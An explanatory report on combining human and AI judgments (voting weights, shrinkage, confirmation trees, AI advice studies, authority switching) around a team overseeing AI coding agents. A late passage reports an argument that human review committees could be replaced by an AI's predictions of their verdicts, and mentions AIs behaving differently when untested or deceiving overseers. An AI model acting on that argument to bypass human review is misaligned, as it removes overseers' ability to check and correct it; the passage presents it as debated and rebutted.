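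Even these extreme weights increase the error only moderately. Compared with equal weights, giving one forecaster all the weight raises the expected squared error by 5%, and the 140% weight raises it by 17%. Such small differences also make it hard to show that any set of weights is better. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones in general settings.

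Equal weights fail when judges differ greatly. In the earlier example of five experts, they lowered accuracy from 90% to 82% because they gave the best expert no extra weight. They also fail when some judges are right less than half the time. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal performance a plausible default under uncertainty, but strong evidence of unequal performance should override that default.

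### How can a team compromise between equal and estimated weights?

Shrinkage starts from equal weights and moves towards the estimates as evidence accumulates. The Bayesian formula does this if the prior is centred on the judges' average competence. Suppose that average is 75% and the team gives the prior as much influence as 20 checked outcomes, so α is 15 and β is 5. Every judge then starts with a weight of ln(15/5) = 1.10. Five correct answers out of five raise a judge's weight to ln(20/5) = 1.39, and three out of five lower it to ln(18/7) = 0.94. With a uniform prior, the same records would give 1.79 and 0.29, a much larger difference than ten answers can justify.

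The team still has to choose how strong to make the prior. A strong prior can hide real differences, and a weak one lets luck determine the weights, which is the same trade-off as in pooling kinds of change.

Another approach is to keep equal weights until the evidence against them is strong enough. Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test for deciding when to abandon equal weights. The test finds the most plausible explanation of the data under which a simple average would still be better, then calculates how surprising the data would be if that explanation were true. In their example, one forecaster's typical error was twice the other's, but ten forecasts from each were too few to reject the simple average.

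In simulations with five judges and 32 to 256 forecasts from each, the test wrongly chose a full set of optimal weights over the simple average in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for cross-validation, which tries the weights on held-out data. It also recognised 91% of the cases in which those weights were better, compared with 80% for cross-validation. However, for four of the eight weighting methods, it wrongly rejected the simple average more often than cross-validation did. For a version of regression that drops weak predictors, it did so 62% of the time. The test also assumes numerical forecasts with normally distributed errors, so a team that combines verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe" would have to adapt it.

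### Should every agent or every source have equal weight?

Suppose the swarm has ten copies of model A and ten of model B. Copies of the same model always give the same answer, each model is right 75% of the time, and the reviewer is right 80% of the time. The two models and the reviewer make independent errors. If each copy and the reviewer get one vote, the reviewer breaks the tie whenever the models disagree, and the team is right 86% of the time.

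Suppose the team replaces four copies of B with copies of A. Model A then has 14 of the 21 votes and decides every vote, so accuracy falls to 75%, although the team has the same information as before. One vote for each source (model A, model B and the reviewer) would keep accuracy at 86% however many copies the team ran.

Real sources are rarely this distinct. Models from different companies share many mistakes, so one vote per model can still give the swarm too much influence. Giving the whole swarm one vote avoids this, but then every disagreement between the reviewer and the swarm is a tie. The team then needs evidence about which is better, or a fixed tiebreaker such as letting the reviewer decide.

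### When is an uncertain weight good enough?

Many errors in the weights make no difference to any decision. With 20 independent agents that are each right 75% of the time, a reviewer whose competence is not above 90% can only break ties. The team therefore makes the same decisions whether it estimates the reviewer's competence at 51% or 89%.

According to Bai and colleagues, accuracy stays constant as a weight changes, then jumps when the weight becomes large or small enough to reverse the outcome of some votes. They also give an upper limit on the average accuracy lost by using estimates that are right on average. Suppose the team has a reviewer estimated at 80% and a swarm and a second engineer each estimated at 75%, with one vote each and every estimate accurate to within five points. Their limit is 4.0 points, but the actual loss could never exceed 0.3 points because a simple majority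 remains the best rule for nearly all of the possible competences.

This suggests an interval rule for individual decisions. The team calculates the verdict for every plausible combination of weights. If the verdict is the same for all of them, the team acts on it. Otherwise, it gathers more evidence or escalates the decision, for example by asking a specialist to examine the change.

Suppose 14 agents call an edit to login code safe and six call it unsafe. The team's records suggest that

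- the reviewer's competence is between 70% and 87%, so their weight is between 0.85 and 1.90;
- each agent's competence is between 70% and 80%, so a single independent vote has a weight between 0.85 and 1.39;
- the average correlation between the agents' errors is between 0.2 and 0.6, so the 20 agents count as between 4.2 and 1.6 effective votes.

The agents' lead is eight votes out of 20, or 40% of the swarm's total weight. It contributes roughly between 0.4 × 1.6 × 0.85 = 0.55 and 0.4 × 4.2 × 1.39 = 2.31 to "safe".

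If the reviewer also says "safe", the total is between 1.39 and 4.21, so the verdict is "safe" for every plausible combination and the team can act on it. If the reviewer says "unsafe", the total is between −1.35 and 1.46, so the verdict depends on which figures are correct and the team should look for more evidence. Examining this change directly would be much quicker than collecting hundreds of outcomes to narrow the ranges, and would also add a checked outcome to everyone's record.

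If the team must decide immediately and has nothing more to learn, it should average over all the possibilities and pick the more probable answer, as a Bayesian would. The interval rule is useful when the team can get more evidence, because it identifies the decisions that evidence might change. The rule can be too cautious, since all three figures are unlikely to be at their worst values at once. It also depends on accurate ranges, so a verdict that looks stable may be wrong if a new model is worse than anything in the records.

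The rule can also create more work than the team can handle. A team that can check only 100 changes a month could face 350 disagreements. It would have to choose which ones to check and settle the others with its best estimate or a fixed rule. It would still need random audits, because the escalated changes are not typical of the rest.

### What if one mistake is worse than the other?

Unequal costs affect not only the threshold for releasing a change but also when it is worth examining further. Suppose releasing an unsafe change costs ten units, delaying a safe one costs one, and a thorough examination costs 0.5 and always finds the right answer. If the probability that the change is safe is s, the expected costs are

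- 10 × (1 − s) for releasing it;
- s for blocking it;
- 0.5 for examining it.

Expected loss is lowest if the process blocks the change when s is below 50%, examines it when s is between 50% and 95%, and releases it when s is above 95%.

When the reviewer agrees with the 14 agents, the plausible totals correspond to a probability between 80% and 98.5% that the change is safe. "Safe" is the more likely answer throughout that range, but releasing the change is not always the better choice. At 80%, releasing it has an expected loss 1.5 units higher than examining it, while at 98.5%, examining it has an expected loss only 0.35 units higher. A team that wants to limit its worst expected loss should therefore examine the change.

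When the reviewer disagrees, the probability is between 21% and 81%. Releasing the change, the most dangerous option, is then clearly wrong, so the team can rule it out without determining who is right. The choice between blocking and examining the change is close, and either could be worse by about 0.3 units, depending on the true probability.

### Should weights have caps and floors?

A cap limits each judge's influence, so a lucky record can't produce an infinite weight. It may also guard against overestimating a judge's competence. In an example with four judges, Bai and colleagues found signs that overestimation reduces accuracy more than underestimation does. They suggest this is because a highly rated judge affects many decisions, while a judge with a low rating matters only in close votes.

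A cap can give an exceptional person too little influence. In the example with five experts, the best one deserves a weight of 2.20. A cap of 2.0 would lower the group's accuracy only from 90% to 89.8%, but a cap of 1.10 would lower it to 85%. The cap should therefore be high enough to affect only weights that the evidence could hardly support.

Capping each agent separately doesn't prevent shared mistakes from adding up, because twenty agents capped at 1.10 can still total 22. A cap on the swarm's total is more useful, and it can be set from checked outcomes. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so their unanimous verdict should have counted for log-odds of only about 2.3.

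A floor of zero stops the team from counting a judge's vote as support for the opposite answer. This matters when records are short, because a good reviewer can get a negative weight by chance. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will get two or fewer out of five right about 6% of the time. With 20 kinds of change and a uniform prior, the team should therefore expect about one negative weight after the first month, even if the reviewer is equally good at everything. Bai and colleagues give another reason to ignore judges with negative weights. If the team reversed their votes, a malicious judge could push the group towards the wrong answer by voting for the right one.

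However, a floor of zero discards useful information if a judge really is wrong most of the time. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of a sensor that has drifted so far from its calibration that it is reliably wrong. A team could allow negative weights only after a long record of poor results, and investigate the cause before relying on those weights.

A floor above zero guarantees the reviewer some weight but not necessarily any influence. Against 20 separately counted agents with a weight of 1.10 each, a reviewer with a floor weight of 0.5 could only break ties. If the team wants to keep learning about the reviewer, it should set a minimum for how often it asks for their judgment, because it can later score even an answer that had no weight in the decision.

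## When should a person's say not depend on measured competence?

Every method so far requires an estimate of how often each party is right, but simple voting rules can work without one. For some decisions, people also dispute whether accuracy should determine who decides.

### A rule with two people and no weights

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a rule with three steps:

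1. A person and an AI judge the same task separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the task, and that answer is final.

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all their errors are independent. The tree then reaches the right answer in three ways:

- the first person and the AI are both right, with probability pq;
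- the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability p(1 − q)p;
- the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − p)qp.

These add up to

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

If the people are right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, the three parts are 0.60, 0.16 and 0.12, so the tree is right 88% of the time. The first person and the AI disagree on 35% of tasks, so the tree uses an average of 1.35 human judgments per task. A majority vote of three such people would be right 89.6% of the time but would use an average of 2.32 judgments per task, even if the third person voted only to break ties.

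The tree is a majority vote among two people and an AI, and it skips the last vote when that vote cannot change the result. Log-odds weights show why it works without an exact estimate of the AI's accuracy. Two people who are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2 × 1.386 = 2.77, so together they should overrule any AI with a lower weight. An AI reaches that weight when it is right about 94% of the time. The tree is therefore the best possible way to combine the three answers if the AI's accuracy is anywhere between 50% and 94%.

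Above that level, the AI is more accurate alone than in the tree. With p at 80%, the tree's accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32q, which is less than q once q exceeds 0.64/0.68, or 94.1%. If the software team's 20 agents made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 99% of the time, and using that vote in a tree would lower accuracy to 96%.

The tree also works fairly well when strengths vary between kinds of task. In the earlier example, the reviewer is better at database migrations and the swarm is better at library updates. With a second reviewer of the same ability, the tree would get 96% of migrations and 83% of library updates right, or about 896 of the month's 1,000 changes. Following the first reviewer everywhere would get 800 right. Following the better party on each kind of task would get 925 right, but the team would have to identify which party that is. However, the tree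 needs about 395 extra human judgments a month.

All these figures assume independent errors, and disputed changes are probably harder than average. With a reviewer at 80% and a swarm at 75%, the tree is more accurate than the reviewer alone only if the second person is right on more than 57% of the disputed changes.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining recorded human and AI judgments from six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. People and AI tended to make the same mistakes. On five of the datasets, people's answers resembled one another even more than they resembled the AI's, so the second person often repeated the first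 person's error.

The team can also adjust the tree to make the more harmful kind of mistake less likely, by changing how many agents must object before the swarm votes "unsafe". At one extreme, the swarm always votes "unsafe", and a change goes out only if both people clear it. Two independent people who are each right 80% of the time would then release 4% of unsafe changes and block 36% of safe ones. If the swarm always voted "safe", they would release 36% of unsafe changes and block 4% of safe ones. Settings between these extremes also use the swarm's judgment.

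### What if the person sees the AI's answer first?

Many organisations use AI as an adviser, so the person sees its answer and then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

The difference came from how each arrangement resolved disagreements between the AI and a person's first answer. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while a second person who judged independently sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. With these rates, the tree resolved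 about 62% of disagreements correctly, compared with 52% for advised people.

Following the AI in every disagreement would also have been right about 62% of the time, so on average the tree gained little or nothing over the AI alone, although this varied between datasets.

Explanations of the AI's advice did not close the gap. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI advisers that gave explanations, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three losses came from a test on fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgment was hardly better than a coin toss.

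The tree required a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Where two experts already judge every case, as European guidelines recommend for mammograms, the tree would reduce their work, but a team with one reviewer would have to find another. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for disagreements. In their estimates, a weak first judge backed by a strong second one was 17 points more accurate than the same judge with AI advice.

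These results come from recombining answers that people had given separately, so nobody acting as the second person knew a case was in dispute. In practice, knowing this might make people more careful, or more inclined to side with a colleague. Keeping the first judgment independent also lets the software team use every checked outcome to score both the reviewer and the swarm, and it may limit any skill loss from relying on AI.

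Research on AI advice more generally finds that people do better with it than without it, but often worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

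In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. With its help, people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's, and their accuracy on pictures of birds rose from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong, but their data do not test this. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis provides little evidence about independent votes.

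Most of those experiments did not involve generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 420 papers that did, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

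Both analyses compare the combination with whichever party did better, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results. The software team has to choose in advance, and it may need almost eight months of checked outcomes to detect a five-point gap, so it cannot count on matching that benchmark.

### Should authority follow accuracy?

One view is that if a team knows whether a person or a machine is more accurate, it should give the decision to the more accurate one. A customer who loses data because of a bad release is no better off if a person approved it.

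*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) develops a model close to this view. It divides each skill into a decision part, such as diagnosing a bug, and an action part, such as writing the fix, and gives every worker, human or AI, an ability for each. A job succeeds if the overall error rate stays below a limit. Suppose a reviewer has an error rate of 20% in diagnosis and 40% in writing fixes, and an agent has the reverse. If the two parts count equally and the limit is 25%, either one working alone averages 30% and fails. If the reviewer diagnoses and the agent writes the fix, the error rate is 20% and the job succeeds.

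Celis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small change in average ability can sharply change the chance of success. This strengthens the case for giving each part of a job to whoever does it best. It also makes mistakes in the ability estimates more serious, because near the point where that chance changes sharply, a small error can mean that a job predicted to succeed fails.

Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind staff, is trying to combine human and AI strengths to oversee AI systems. It plans to spend its first six months building better judges, which could be people, AI systems or both.

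The accuracy view does not always apply. It requires that the team have enough checked outcomes to know who is better, and that the question have a right answer that does not depend on what people want.

### What if people are the standard?

How much personal data a new feature should collect is partly a question of values, unlike whether a database migration will corrupt customer records, which is a question of fact. Jain and colleagues describe human feedback as critical for aligning AI with human values. A stronger claim is that people are right about human values by definition, because something is a human value only if people hold it. On this view, accuracy weights do not apply to people's considered judgment about values, because there is no outcome to score it against.

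People can still misjudge what they value when they are rushed or poorly informed, and a randomly chosen group may be bad at turning its values into rules. Supporters of the claim therefore appeal to what people would endorse under good conditions, for example after careful discussion among people from different backgrounds.

One objection is that human judgments may be too inconsistent to serve as a standard. People's conclusions can depend on an argument's framing or on what they happen to have read. Discussion may not fix this, and some people may regard their quick reactions as part of what they value. An AI might do better to learn a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

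A more radical objection is that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals does not need to meet if the AI can accurately predict its verdict. The committee is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could make that prediction. Leaving the committee out might even be safer, because an AI could manipulate real people, whereas a prediction built into its decision procedure might be better protected.

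Someone still has to check whether an AI's predictions of people's verdicts are accurate, and only people's actual verdicts can show this. If the AI passes the test, people could take part less often, but the checks would have to continue because values change. The AI might also behave differently once it knew that nobody was testing it, or learn to deceive the people who rely on it.

Under this exchange, people keep authority over the standard but not necessarily over each decision. The scarcity of outcomes also becomes a problem again. To be 95% confident that an AI's predictions are wrong less than 1% of the time, the team would need to see them match about 300 real verdicts in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of question tested.

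Factual decisions can contain a value judgment too. Log-odds weights help the team estimate how likely a change is to be safe, but not how much worse it is to release an unsafe change than to delay a safe one. People can make that judgment, and so set the threshold for releasing a change, while accuracy determines the weights. But a single reviewer has no special claim to make it, because the consequences fall mainly on customers and the company.

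### Accountability and the power to correct errors

Another argument for human authority is that courts and employers can hold a human expert responsible for a decision in a way they cannot with an algorithm. This argument does not depend on people being more accurate or defining the standard. Berger and colleagues cite it as a reason to keep people involved even where AI performs better, and note that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses.

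A person who can intervene may also be able to correct a failure that past records did not predict, and average accuracy leaves out the value of this. Suppose that in one month out of ten, a faulty release cuts the swarm's accuracy on library updates from 90% to 40%. The swarm's average is still 85%, well above the reviewer's 65%, so a rule based on long-run accuracy would always select the swarm's answer. But if the reviewer noticed the fault after a week and took over, about 94 more of that month's 500 updates would be right than if the swarm had continued.

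Critics reply that a formal right to intervene protects little if the person is overloaded. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval can become a burden. The software team's reviewer handles about 50 changes a day, with less than ten minutes for each. If the agents produced ten times as many changes, the reviewer would have less than a minute for each and could hardly examine them, but would still be accountable for every approval.

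The tree avoids part of this problem because the first person must give an answer before seeing the AI's, so they can't just click "approve". This also means that at least one person has independently chosen each final answer. But a person who rushes can still give careless answers, and the tree may then accept an unsafe change if the swarm has also missed the danger.

A team can test whether its oversight works without estimating relative competence precisely. It could plant 20 unsafe changes among the reviewer's normal work, with a safeguard that prevents their release. An attentive reviewer might catch 80% of them and an overloaded one 30%. If the team treated 11 or more catches as a pass, it would misclassify either reviewer less than 2% of the time. Showing that the reviewer was five percentage points better than the swarm would take far more than 20 changes. The reviewer must not know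 which changes are planted, and the planted faults must resemble real ones.

### Hand-off costs and the right to override

Transferring control takes time and effort, because a reviewer who takes over from the swarm has to stop other work and learn what the agents have already done. Mirsky and colleagues describe earlier rules for transferring control that weigh the quality of each party's decisions against delays and the burden of coordination.

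*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes these costs and a person's right to override in a formal rule. At any moment, either the person or the machine has control. The person can take control without the machine's agreement, but the machine needs the person's agreement to take it back.

Suppose the machine has control. Let D be the extra future cost the team expects if the machine keeps control instead of the person. A takeover costs the person h, mostly in attention and effort, and an agreed handover costs the machine's side an additional a. If the machine has not offered to hand over, the person actually follows through on an override with probability p. Compared with leaving the machine in control, the expected savings are

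- pD − h if the person overrides without the machine's agreement;
- D − h − a if the two agree on a handover.

Overriding is worthwhile if D is greater than h/p. It is better than an agreed handover if D is less than a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

p > h/(h + a).

In the paper's simulation, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 60%. If the person follows through 70% of the time, overriding alone is best when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is best above that. If the person follows through only 30% of the time, overriding alone is never best. The machine should keep control when D is below 0.5, and the two should arrange a handover when D is higher. By the same reasoning, a person who has control should hand it over only if the expected saving exceeds h + a, which is 0.5.

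The same logic can justify leaving a slightly worse party in charge. Suppose the swarm is right about one kind of change 75% of the time, and the reviewer would be right 80% of the time. Taking over would prevent 2.5 mistakes a month. If taking over is itself as bad as three mistakes, it isn't worthwhile for one month but is for two. If the reviewer is only 50% likely to follow through, the takeover is worth trying only if following through would prevent at least six mistakes, and a new version of the agents could arrive before it had prevented that many.

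Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule in a simulation of a drone descending to a target altitude. The rule's total penalty was 40.5, which was 6% lower than when the simulated person always had control (43.2) and 11% lower than when the machine did (45.6). A simpler rule that called in the person whenever the drone was too far off target had a penalty of 55.3, worse than never switching. It switched less often than their rule did, so it probably did badly because of when it switched, since a switch in this model adds a larger penalty when the drone is further off target.

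The simulation used a made-up operator whose chance of following through on an override changed on a fixed schedule. In a real system, the team could estimate p by counting how often the person overrides when they have the opportunity, without checking any answers. But p measures readiness to intervene, so someone who often overrides good decisions would also have a high p. The rule also needs D, which depends on how well each party would perform. Banik and Hovakimyan could calculate D because they had programmed both controllers, but the software team would have to estimate it from outcomes it has checked.
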